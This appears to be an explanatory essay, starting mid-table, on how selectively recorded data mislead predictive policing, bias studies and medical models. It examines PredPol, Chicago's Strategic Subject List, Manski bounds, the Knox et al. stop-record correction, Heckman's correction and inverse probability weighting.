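| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Success rate of predictions | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

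The success rates are low partly because the software produced so many boxes. With 5,722 predictions and 139 crimes, even a forecaster that put one box on every crime would have had a success rate of 2.4%. The share of crimes matched is more informative. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the same number of boxes placed at random would have matched very roughly 2% of the robberies and assaults and 4% of the burglaries. The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. However, a simple map of past crimes would also do better than random guessing, and The Markup didn't test one.

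Unreported crime can't explain the low success rates. If victims reported 41% of violent crimes, the national figure that The Markup cites, and the unreported ones were just as likely to fall inside the boxes, counting them would raise the success rate for robbery and assault from 0.6% to about 1.4%. An officer sent to a box would still almost always find nothing. In Plainfield, then, the predictions were inaccurate and the police didn't act on them, so there was hardly any opportunity for a feedback loop.

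PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and by October 2023 it was planning to close at the end of the year. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction model's source code.

### The Los Angeles trials

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from its own founders and advisers. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested the algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. The algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes on a map per shift, and a random draw each day determined which set the officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers didn't know there were two sources. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

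In the Southwest division, the researchers measured each method's accuracy on days when officers had the other method's boxes. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. Random boxes would have contained about 1%. The algorithm also captured a larger share of crimes than an analyst did in two districts of Kent, England, with 9.8% against 6.8% in one and 6.8% against 4.0% in the other. This is good evidence that the algorithm forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did. The researchers scored both methods against the same police files, so the test couldn't detect errors that both inherited from unreported crime.

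The algorithm may have outperformed the analyst mainly because its boxes moved less. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Its predictions were therefore much like a map of long-term hot spots. The researchers compared it with maps of the previous three and seven days but not, in this trial, with a map of the previous year.

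They also concluded that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure comes from a regression of the form

crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

where μ is the expected number of crimes in a division with no such patrols. For the algorithm's boxes, β was about −0.00098, or roughly one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. For the analysts' boxes it was −0.00047, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is about 0.0005, with a standard error of nearly 0.0007, so it could easily be due to chance. Two members of the team acknowledged in a later paper, written with another researcher, that the trial was not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts.

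The regression has another weakness. The random draw determined which map officers carried, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They patrolled the boxes when they had time between calls. On quiet days they would have had more time to do this and there would have been less crime, even if patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem. In Foothill, there were 346 target crimes on the 62 days when officers had the algorithm's boxes and 347 on the 62 days when they had the analyst's. The corresponding figures were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day in North Hollywood, and 981 and 986 crimes in Southwest, over 117 days each. Such noisy figures could hide a benefit of a few per cent, but the trial didn't establish one. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes another field trial, in which predictions of high-risk blocks did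 not reduce property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. That trial was also small, and some units may not have carried out the programme properly.

### Arrests by ethnicity in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to look for racial bias, comparing arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the analysts' days. It found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The total number of arrests in each division was about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days.

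This evidence is useful because it comes from real patrols and a random draw. It shows no sign that replacing an analyst with this algorithm changed the ethnic mix of arrests. But the test couldn't reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. If police files overstated crime in Latino neighbourhoods, for instance, both methods might send officers there, and the mix of arrests would be the same on algorithm days and analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues say the test can't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had too little data on stops and searches to rule out an effect on those.

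The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. Because the two kinds of day alternated at random, crimes recorded on both went into the same database, which both methods used. A loop that gradually distorted the database would have affected both methods.

Inside the boxes, police made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days as on the analysts'. The researchers attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar on both sets of days in two divisions, and in Foothill they were lower on the algorithm's days (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Dividing arrests by recorded crime assumes that recorded crime is a fair measure of actual crime, which critics of the software dispute.

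Comparing an algorithm with an analyst also doesn't show how patrols are distributed between groups. The Markup describes another 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. PredPol didn't adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

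### A feedback effect outside the laboratory

The simulations of feedback loops had to assume how patrols affect the records. In *Algorithmic Policing*, the economist Ranae Jabri (2023) estimated these effects in an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police there added two kinds of burglary to the list of crimes that the software predicted, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept generating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received afterward if the list had stayed the same.

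Making a box live reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Crime didn't appear to move to the surrounding boxes. But reports of gunshots rose by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to call when police were nearby.

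Gunshot reports were one of the algorithm's inputs, so patrols did produce entries that would raise the next forecast for the same place. But the fall in other crimes, which would lower the forecast, was about five times as large as the rise in gunshot reports. In this jurisdiction, patrols therefore probably lowered later forecasts more than they raised them. The effect might have been the opposite with a program trained mainly on gunshot reports, and Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

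The study also found a racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial did not. In live boxes, arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The disparity was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019) but only marginally significant in the boxes alone. Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from the boxes, so the estimates depend on the old and new boxes being comparable. Even so, the study provides stronger evidence about deterrence than the Los Angeles regression, because it doesn't rely on how much free time officers had.

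### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago tried to predict which people would be involved in shootings. The first version of its Strategic Subject List, issued in March 2013, used only arrest records and the names of homicide victims. For each person, it counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with that person, and the victims who had been arrested with someone else who had. Recent links counted for more. Police headquarters then edited the results using its own intelligence and sent district commanders a list of 426 people.

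Saunders and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, followed the programme for a year, during which Chicago had 405 homicides.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Victims per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 704 |
| Linked to an earlier victim, not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 360 |
| Arrested before, no link | 855,527 | 253 | 30 |
| No criminal record | About 2 million | 85 | About 4 |

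People on the list were in far more danger than the average resident, but the list included only three of the 405 victims. Selection explains some of the omissions. The 85 victims with no criminal record could not have been on the list, because the model could find links only through arrests. Another 253 had records but no link to an earlier victim. The model could have identified the other 67 from their links, but it missed 64 of them. People on the list were only about twice as likely to be killed as other people with such links, and that ratio is uncertain because it is based on three deaths.

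Commanders received no practical guidance on what to do with the names. RAND's researchers watched 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two thirds didn't mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. Officers did so more often, but the people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list appeared.

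But people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as comparable people who weren't on it, an estimate based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. They were misusing a model that predicted who might be killed. This may have helped to solve some shootings, as Saunders and colleagues point out. It would also make arrest records a poor test of the list, since being on it affected who was investigated.

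Later versions had more inputs, including age, past victimisation and arrests for violence or weapons. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by one version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement, but neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police were using the fifth version by the time RAND published its evaluation of the first.

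The inspector general found that the model scored everybody arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. The police had no identification number for victims who had never been arrested, so the model left them out. It could therefore score someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour but not someone with a gunshot wound. The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, as though the person had committed the crime.

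The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019, so they did not reflect new arrests, and people who should have dropped off the list stayed on it. Every officer could see the scores but had little training in what they meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought everyone was. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019. Selection determined which people the model had data on, but better records alone would not have made the programme work, because officers misunderstood the list and had no plan for using it.

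### Using predictions to examine the police

A model that has learned the habits of a police force can also be used to study them. Rotaru, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals signature of enforcement bias in US cities*, trained a model on records of crimes and arrests in Chicago. It predicted crimes a week ahead in areas about 1,000 feet across, with an AUC of about 0.90. This doesn't contradict the result in Plainfield, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks areas by risk. When crime in any one area is rare, most of the areas a model flags can still be false alarms.

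When the researchers then raised the amount of crime in the model, predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones. This suggested to them that police under pressure move resources towards wealthier areas. They found similar signs of bias in eight American cities.

Selective records make sense here because the question is about the institution that made them. But the extra crime existed only in the model, and nobody observed a police force responding to it. The pattern might also arise if the kinds of crime in poorer neighbourhoods are harder to solve or witnesses there are less willing to talk to the police. The result is better treated as a reason to examine how a force assigns its officers than as a measurement of bias.

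### Police and border systems since 2025

British officials are still looking for ways to predict demand on the police. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviewed 62 papers containing 1,114 analyses and identified 49 predictors of crimes and other incidents. Deprivation, for example, was associated with more burglary, robbery and theft. The review covers associations rather than causes, and it doesn't evaluate prediction software.

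The review is about demand, meaning events that require police action, so forecasting recorded incidents suits its purpose. However, it calls the evidence for a predictor "good" if there are at least seven analyses of it. That rating reflects how often researchers studied the predictor, and seven analyses of similarly selective records could share the same error.

The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras to monitor drivers far from the border. An algorithm flagged vehicles based on their origin, destination and route, and local police sometimes stopped the drivers on the Border Patrol's behalf. If Border Patrol agents judge such a system by what they find in the cars they stop, they face the problem of selective labels. They can't tell whether the flagged routes are more suspicious than others unless they also stop some drivers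 for unrelated reasons.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It also concerns predictions about individuals, so it generally wouldn't cover a program like PredPol, which ranks places.

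The rule would be harder to apply to Chicago's list. The list's first version scored people by whom they had been arrested with, which looks like profiling, but headquarters staff edited the results before anyone used them. A court would have to decide whether the assessment still rested "solely" on the profile after that review. The rule addresses the unfairness of treating someone as a suspect because of their associates, but it doesn't require police to check whether their records represent the crimes that people suffer.

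## What selected records can establish without further assumptions

A police force or hospital that doesn't know how selective its records are can still draw some conclusions from them. It can give lower and upper bounds instead of a single estimate. These bounds are often disappointingly wide, but they don't depend on a guess about the missing cases.

### Worst-case bounds

A hypothetical court releases 600 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 120 of those 600 (20%) fail to return. A researcher wants to know what share of the 1,000 would have failed to return if the court had released them all.

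Nobody knows what the 400 detained defendants would have done. If all of them would have returned, the total is 120 failures, or 12%. If none would have, it is 520, or 52%. The true share must therefore lie between 12% and 52%. The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of analysis in 1989, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds from the law of total probability:

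P(fail) = P(fail | released) × P(released) + P(fail | detained) × P(detained)

The court's files supply every term except P(fail | detained), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.12, and setting it to 1 gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.52. The width of this range always equals the share of cases with no outcome, here 40%. With a million defendants instead of 1,000, the range would still be 40 points wide.

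Analysts usually avoid such a range by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, so that detained defendants would have failed to return as often as released ones. This gives a single estimate of 20%. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it is hard to believe here because judges try to detain the riskier defendants. A weaker assumption is that detained defendants are on average at least as risky as released ones. The range is then 20% to 52%, with the usual estimate at the bottom.

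### Bounds for the two districts

In district A, 40 of the 1,000 residents are on file as victims, and any number of the other 960 could also be victims. Without further assumptions, the share of victims could be anywhere from 4% to 100% in A, and from 2% to 100% in B.

A limit on the recording probability helps much more. If an agent has good grounds, perhaps from a survey of victims, to believe that the police record between 20% and 50% of offences in each district, it can infer that the actual number of offences in each district is between two and five times the recorded number.

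| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offences | 40 | 20 |
| Fewest actual offences | 80 | 40 |
| Most actual offences | 200 | 100 |

The ranges overlap, so the files don't show which district has more crime. A could have 80 offences and B 100, or A could have 200 and B 40. The ratio of A's crime to B's is therefore between 0.8 and 5. That range includes the true ratio of one and the ratio of two that the agent would get by taking the files at face value.

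To narrow the comparison, the agent could limit how far the two recording probabilities differ, since

offences in A ÷ offences in B = 2 × (recording probability in B ÷ recording probability in A)

If neither probability is more than 1.5 times the other, the ratio is between 1.33 and 3, and A has more crime. The agent could defend this limit with Levitt's survey data, in which the highest city reporting rate for robbery was about 1.5 times the lowest. But in this example the police record 40% of offences in A and 20% in B, so both the assumption and the conclusion are false. Reporting rates in Bogotá's districts differed by a factor of about 2.5. With a limit of 2.5, the ratio is again between 0.8 and 5.

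Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. A report can state what would overturn its conclusion. Here, A has more crime than B unless the police record at least twice as large a share of A's offences as of B's.

Assuming that several groups have the same true rate can also narrow the range of possible values. In Manski's example, an analyst has data on the patients of three clinicians and calculates a range for each group's chance of survival: 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

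The combined range is only as credible as the assumption that the groups are alike. Suppose these are bounds on survival under a particular treatment. The third clinician gave it to half of the patients, and all of them survived. The second gave it to 60%, and only a third of them survived. For both groups to have a 55% survival rate if everyone were treated, the treatment would have to save only 10% of the third clinician's untreated patients but about 88% of the second's. That is possible if the two clinicians chose patients in nearly opposite ways, but an analyst should want evidence that they did.

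### Bias hidden in records of police stops

In these examples, missing outcomes leave a range of possible answers. Selection can also make comparisons between recorded cases misleading, even when the question is only about those cases. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) studies this problem in records of police stops, which researchers often use to test whether officers treat people differently by race.

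Suppose officers encounter equal numbers of minority and white civilians in the same circumstances. In 100 encounters with each group, officers see a serious offence and stop the person whatever their race. In another 100 with each group, they see something ambiguous and stop only the minority civilians. They use force in 40% of the serious stops and 10% of the ambiguous ones, regardless of race.

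Ten minority civilians experienced force in stops that would not have happened if they had been white. Yet officers appear harsher on white people in the files, which show force in 50 of 200 minority stops (25%) and 40 of 100 white stops (40%). Controlling for the time and place of the stop wouldn't correct this, because the 100 white people whom officers let pass aren't in the files.

Knox and colleagues derive a correction that uses ρ, the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person:

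excess force per minority stop = minority force rate − (1 − ρ) × white force rate

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the excess is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.05. Over 200 stops, that gives the ten extra uses of force.

The correction assumes that officers report all force and never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority person pass. It also assumes that officers encounter both groups in the same circumstances, once the analyst has adjusted for recorded details such as precinct and time of day. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption is strong, and that without it the range of possible answers is too wide to be informative.

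Even a known ρ gives only bounds on the average effect across all stops, white as well as minority. A point estimate would also require knowing how much force officers would have used on the stopped white people had they been minorities, which the files don't show because they mix serious and ambiguous minority stops. Knox and colleagues also assume that force is at least as likely in stops that would happen regardless of race as in discriminatory ones. Under that assumption, between 25 and 50 of the 50 uses of force against minority civilians in the example were in the 100 serious stops, so the average effect of race is between −1.7 and +6.7 percentage points.

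### The estimates for New York

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about five million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013, reanalysing a study by the economist Roland Fryer. The stop records alone are consistent with any value of ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The researchers took ρ, the share of stops of Black civilians that were discriminatory, from two earlier studies. One compared stops with previous arrests in each racial group, and the researchers calculated from it that ρ was 32%. In the other, police found evidence of the suspected crime on 3.8% of white suspects and 2.5% of Black suspects. If the discriminatory stops produced no evidence and the rest produced it at the white rate, ρ was 1 − 2.5/3.8, or 34%. It was higher if the discriminatory stops produced some evidence.

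The close agreement between the two studies is somewhat reassuring, but both used New York stop records, and the first also used arrests as a measure of crime. Knox and colleagues think the first study's figure is probably too low, because earlier discrimination would have inflated the number of minority arrests.

With ρ set to 32%, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo estimated that officers handcuffed Black civilians at least 15.5 more times per 1,000 stops than they would have handcuffed white civilians. The standard comparison gave 3.9. The article's table has a range of 16.6 to 19.1 because a coding error set ρ to 35% in those calculations. They acknowledged the error in *Corrigendum* (2026) and say it doesn't affect their conclusions. The standard comparison found no significant racial difference in how often officers pushed Hispanic civilians against a wall, but the corrected estimate in their *Erratum*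 (2020) was at least 22 extra cases per 1,000 stops.

The lower bound for handcuffing depends heavily on ρ, the share of stops that were discriminatory. The published figures imply a lower bound of about 7.6 if that share was 10%.

An estimated 39% of the 779,894 recorded uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, compared with 10% in the standard analysis. The 10% figure means that officers used force on white civilians they stopped at 90% of the rate for minority civilians they stopped. If 32% of the minority stops were themselves discriminatory (ρ = 0.32), the discriminatory share of force is roughly 1 − 0.68 × 0.9, or 39%. The estimate would still be 32% if officers had used force equally often on everyone they stopped. Most of the estimate therefore reflects the decision to stop people, and it is only as reliable as the outside evidence on those stops.

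### When the records are enough

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that selected records can be enough to answer a narrower question. They consider a prosecutor who reads the files of people the police have arrested and decides whom to charge. Even if the police discriminated in making the arrests, a researcher can still find out whether the prosecutor discriminates, because the prosecutor learns each person's race only after the arrest.

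In an invented example, police arrest 200 Black people, half of them on weak evidence, and 100 white people, ten of them on weak evidence. The prosecutor charges 80% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones, regardless of race. Overall, the prosecutor charges 50% of the Black people and 74% of the white people. Among cases with equally strong evidence, the charging rates are the same for both groups, which correctly shows that the prosecutor's decisions don't depend on race.

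This works under a condition called subset ignorability, which requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded details, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would treat the case if the file described the person as Black, or as white. The condition fails if the prosecutor uses information that the researcher lacks and that differs by race. Each combination of recorded details must also occur among both Black and white arrested people.

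Gaebler and colleagues simulated data in which both the police and the prosecutor discriminated. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of discrimination in charging 94% to 96% of the time when the researcher had everything the prosecutor saw, but only 1% to 30% of the time when the arresting officer's report was missing.

The researchers then examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county. After adjusting for the details on file, they estimated that prosecutors charged Black people 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white people, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points less to 0.2 points more. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging, though the data lacked some evidence that prosecutors use, such as forensic results. A missing factor as influential as criminal history would not have changed the sign of the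 estimate, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have.

Even a fair prosecutor can pass on the effects of unfair arrests. In the same county, prosecutors charged Black and white people arrested for drug possession at nearly identical rates, but 62% of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of residents.

### Which position fits police force

The stop example shows where the two positions differ if we change only how often officers use force in ambiguous stops and still assume that they ignore race once they have stopped someone.

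| Force in ambiguous stops | 10% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stops with force | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| White stops with force | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Gap in the files (points) | −15 | 0 | +10 |
| True bias in force after a stop (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess force per minority stop, including bias in stopping (points) | +5 | +20 | +30 |

When ambiguous and serious stops involve force equally often, subset ignorability holds and the files correctly show no bias after the stop. However, they don't capture the 20 points that come from the decision to stop. The standard comparison understates the total bias in all three columns, as Knox and colleagues warn. When ρ is known, their formula gives the correct total in each column.

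In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox and colleagues responded to the defence of subset ignorability. According to *Bias both ways*, a commentary on the dispute, they dismiss the condition as "knife edge", meaning that it would hold only by a precise coincidence. The commentary describes it as more of a border, because beyond it the bias can run the other way. In the 60% column, for example, officers appear in the files to discriminate after a stop, although they don't, and the files miss two thirds of the total effect of race.

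On police use of force, Knox and colleagues have the better case. The officer who decides to stop someone usually also decides whether to use force, and the suspicion behind both decisions rarely appears fully in the files. Gaebler and colleagues say that cases with a single decision-maker are difficult, especially those involving force. Their argument is more convincing for prosecutors who work from a written file. An agent with the same files could learn much about how prosecutors decide, but not how often people of each race commit crimes.

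### An upper bound for medical models

Developers of medical models often have data from one hospital and want to know how a model would perform across a country. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) estimates how large the model's average error could be there. The method needs full data on the wider population for at least one factor that affects who gets into the hospital's files, such as income, but only averages and variances for the other factors.

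The bound multiplies the model's error on each hospital patient by two weights. One corrects the mix of patients for the factors with full data. The other is set to the worst case for the remaining factors.

In a simplified, invented example, a model's only mistake is to miss an illness, and its error rate depends on whether patients have insurance and a job.

| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
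| Insured | 5% | 15% |
| Uninsured | 10% | 30% |

In the hospital, 80% of patients are insured, and 90% of both the insured and the uninsured are employed. The model's error rate there is 7.2%. If half of the country's population is insured, correcting for insurance raises the estimate to 9%. The developer doesn't know what share of each group is employed nationally, so the upper bound applies the error rate for unemployed patients to everyone in each group. That rate is 15% for one group and 30% for the other, and because the groups are the same size, the bound is the average, 22.5%.

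The researchers tested the method on All of Us, a large American research database, by selecting biased samples from it and predicting 19 health outcomes. The estimated bound was at least as high as the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. On fully artificial data, the figures were 90% and 50%.

The bound was reasonably tight, exceeding the true log loss by at most 0.17 in 95% of the All of Us tests. That margin is still noticeable, since a model that predicted a 50% probability for everyone would have a log loss of 0.69. In two tests with real selection, which used hospital data to predict high blood pressure and diabetes in All of Us, the estimates were close to the true error.

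Unlike Manski's bounds, this bound can be too low. It assumes that the identified factors fully explain who is in the files, and that every kind of person in the population has some chance of being there. The first assumption fails if people come to hospital because they have the illness the model predicts and the identified factors don't account for this. Small samples and strong selection can undermine the estimate as well. The "true" outcomes in All of Us also come from medical records, which omit undiagnosed illness.

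### Acting on a range

Many researchers find bounds too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954 but later wrote that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. The bounds on victims in districts A and B support this complaint, since their upper limits are 100% and no police chief could plan patrols with them.

Manski replies that a precise figure is no more useful than a wide range if it rests on an assumption nobody can defend, and he calls the habit of reporting such figures "incredible certitude". A wide range shows that the data don't settle the question. Researchers can try to narrow the range by collecting new data or by modelling the selection process, as in Heckman's correction, but they should state any assumptions they used to do so.

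A wide range still allows a decision. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose a city can run a programme in district A or district B that prevents 10% of offences there, and that A has 80 to 200 offences and B has 40 to 100. If the city chooses A, the worst case is that the programme prevents eight offences when it would have prevented ten in B, a shortfall of two. If the city chooses B, the worst case is that the programme prevents four when it would have prevented 20 in A, a shortfall of 16. The city should therefore choose A, even though it doesn't know which district has more crime.

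If the city can divide the programme, the same rule puts about 89% of it in A and 11% in B, which reduces the worst shortfall to 1.8. This answer depends on the most extreme values in the range. A city that thought 200 offences in A very unlikely might prefer to assign probabilities to the possible values and maximise the expected benefit, but it would then need to defend those probabilities.

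## Correcting estimates by modelling the selection process

Bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the missing cases. Economists and statisticians can often get a single estimate by modelling how cases enter the files, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how accurate that model is.

### Heckman's correction

The best-known method is a two-step correction that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. It has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is on record:

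outcome: y = βx + ε

selection: y is on record if γz + v > 0

Here *x* stands for the measured facts that affect the outcome, and *z* for the measured facts that affect whether anyone records it. ε and *v* stand for the unmeasured facts that affect the outcome and its recording, respectively. The problem arises when ε and *v* are correlated, as when doctors test the patients who look unwell.

If ε and *v* follow a joint normal distribution, with the variance of *v* set to one, then

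average y on record = βx + cλ, where λ = φ(γz) ÷ Φ(γz)

φ is the height of the normal curve at γz, Φ is the area to its left, which equals the chance that the case is on record, and *c* is the covariance of ε and *v*. An ordinary regression leaves out the term cλ, which biases its results, as Winship and Mare explain in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (1992). The value of λ is 1.40 for cases with a 20% chance of being on record, 0.80 at 50% and 0.29 at 84%, and it approaches zero as recording becomes certain. Heckman's method first estimates each case's chance of being on record, which gives λ, and then adds λ to the regression as an extra variable.

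Suppose two clinics have similar patients, with a true average blood sugar of 100 at each. Clinic A has its own testing machine and tests 84% of its patients, while Clinic B sends samples away and tests 50%. Doctors at both tend to test the patients who worry them most. If *c* is 10, and λ is 0.29 at A and 0.80 at B, the average on file is 102.9 at A (100 + 10 × 0.29) and 108 at B (100 + 10 × 0.80). A researcher who knows only the testing rates and these averages can recover *c* by dividing the gap between the averages, 5.1, by the gap in λ, 0.51. Subtracting 10 × 0.80 from B's 108 then gives the true average of 100.

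This works because the machine affects who gets a test but not how ill the patients are. If A's patients were sicker, with a true average of 105, the average in the files would be 107.9 at A and 108 at B. The researcher would find almost no selection and conclude that the average was about 108 at both clinics.

Without a variable like the machine, the same facts determine both βx and λ, and only the curved shape of λ separates them. That shape comes from assuming a normal distribution, and Winship and Mare write that researchers can seldom justify this assumption on substantive grounds. They review studies of a simpler model, used to estimate an average. In those studies, wrongly assuming normality did little harm when 75% of cases were on record, but the bias was almost always substantial when fewer than half were. American police learn of fewer than half of all crimes, so their files fall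 in that lower range.

Police files also lack a list of unrecorded cases, which the first step needs. Where such a list exists, modelling selection can change a conclusion. Winship and Mare describe research by Manski and David Wise on American college admission tests. Studies of students within colleges had found that test scores did little to predict who would graduate. When Manski and Wise also modelled who applied, who got in and who attended, the scores strongly predicted graduation.

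### A test against an experiment

Researchers can rarely check such a correction, because the outcomes they would need are missing. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, found a way to test a similar correction. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration in the United States gave temporary jobs to people with very poor prospects, including women on welfare, former offenders and former drug addicts. The programme chose participants at random from qualified applicants, so comparing them with the applicants not chosen gives a trustworthy estimate of its effect on later earnings.

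LaLonde then compared the participants with people from two national surveys instead of with the rejected applicants, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. Selection here determines who joins a programme rather than who enters a file, but Heckman's correction works the same way. The table shows the estimated effect on annual earnings, in 1982 dollars.

| Method | Women | Men |
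|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $851 | $886 |
| Ordinary regression, survey comparison groups | $1,041 to $2,097 | −$1,228 to −$805 |
| Heckman's correction, same groups | $439 to $1,747 | −$1,333 to $213 |

The ranges for Heckman's correction reflect different surveys and different choices about which variables affect joining the programme but not earnings. LaLonde concluded that the correction did no worse than ordinary regression and might do better. That seems fair, since most corrected estimates were closer to the experimental result. But an economist without the experiment would not have known which estimate to believe, and four of the six estimates for men suggested that a helpful programme had lowered earnings. The estimates for men were also imprecise, with standard errors of about $600 to $900.

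Standard checks didn't always identify the bad estimates. One comparison group, of out-of-work women on welfare, had nearly the same characteristics and earlier earnings as the participants. It passed the same checks as the real control group, but ordinary regression using it overstated the programme's effect by about $2,100.

Researchers have reanalysed these data for decades. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that nonexperimental methods can sometimes reproduce the experimental result. Much of the original difficulty came from large differences between the groups. In 1975 the men in the experiment earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the two surveys. When researchers keep only people who have close counterparts in the other group, various modern methods give similar answers.

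Imbens and Xu also ran placebo tests, which estimate the programme's effect on earnings from before it began. These estimates should be close to zero, but in these data they generally weren't. Several methods can therefore agree because they share a false assumption, in this case that the recorded facts capture every relevant difference between the groups.

### Weighting by the inverse recording probability

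Another correction makes each recorded case stand in for similar cases that are missing. Its weight is

weight = 1 ÷ recording probability

so a case with a 20% chance of being on record counts five times. In an invented example, a child-protection hotline receives 1,000 calls, and caseworkers learn whether a child has suffered serious harm only if they investigate.

| | Family with earlier reports | Family with none |
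|---|---|---|
| Calls | 500 | 500 |
| Investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Harm found | 120 | 10 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted number harmed | 150 | 50 |

Caseworkers found harm in 130 of 500 investigations, or 26%. The weighted total is 200 out of 1,000 calls, or 20%. This is correct if caseworkers chose calls to investigate at random within each group.

They probably didn't choose which calls to investigate at random. If they picked the worst cases by signs that nobody wrote down, the weights can't correct for it. Suppose only ten of the 400 uninvestigated calls about families with no earlier reports involved harm. The true number of harm cases among all calls about such families is then 20 instead of 50, and the overall rate is 17%.

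Weighting also becomes unstable when the recording probability is small. If caseworkers investigate one in 100 calls of some kind, each investigation gets a weight of 100, so one extra finding of harm adds 100 to the estimated total. If they never investigate such calls, the weight is undefined (1 ÷ 0), and no recorded case can represent the missing ones.

### When officials never record some cases

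*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this last problem is normal when officials' decisions determine which outcomes become known. Standard corrections require every case to have some chance of being on record, a condition called positivity. But officials decide by predicting the same outcome the researcher wants to learn. If a case looks obvious to all of them, they make the same choice and the outcome stays unknown. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to people who are never released, however complete the files are.

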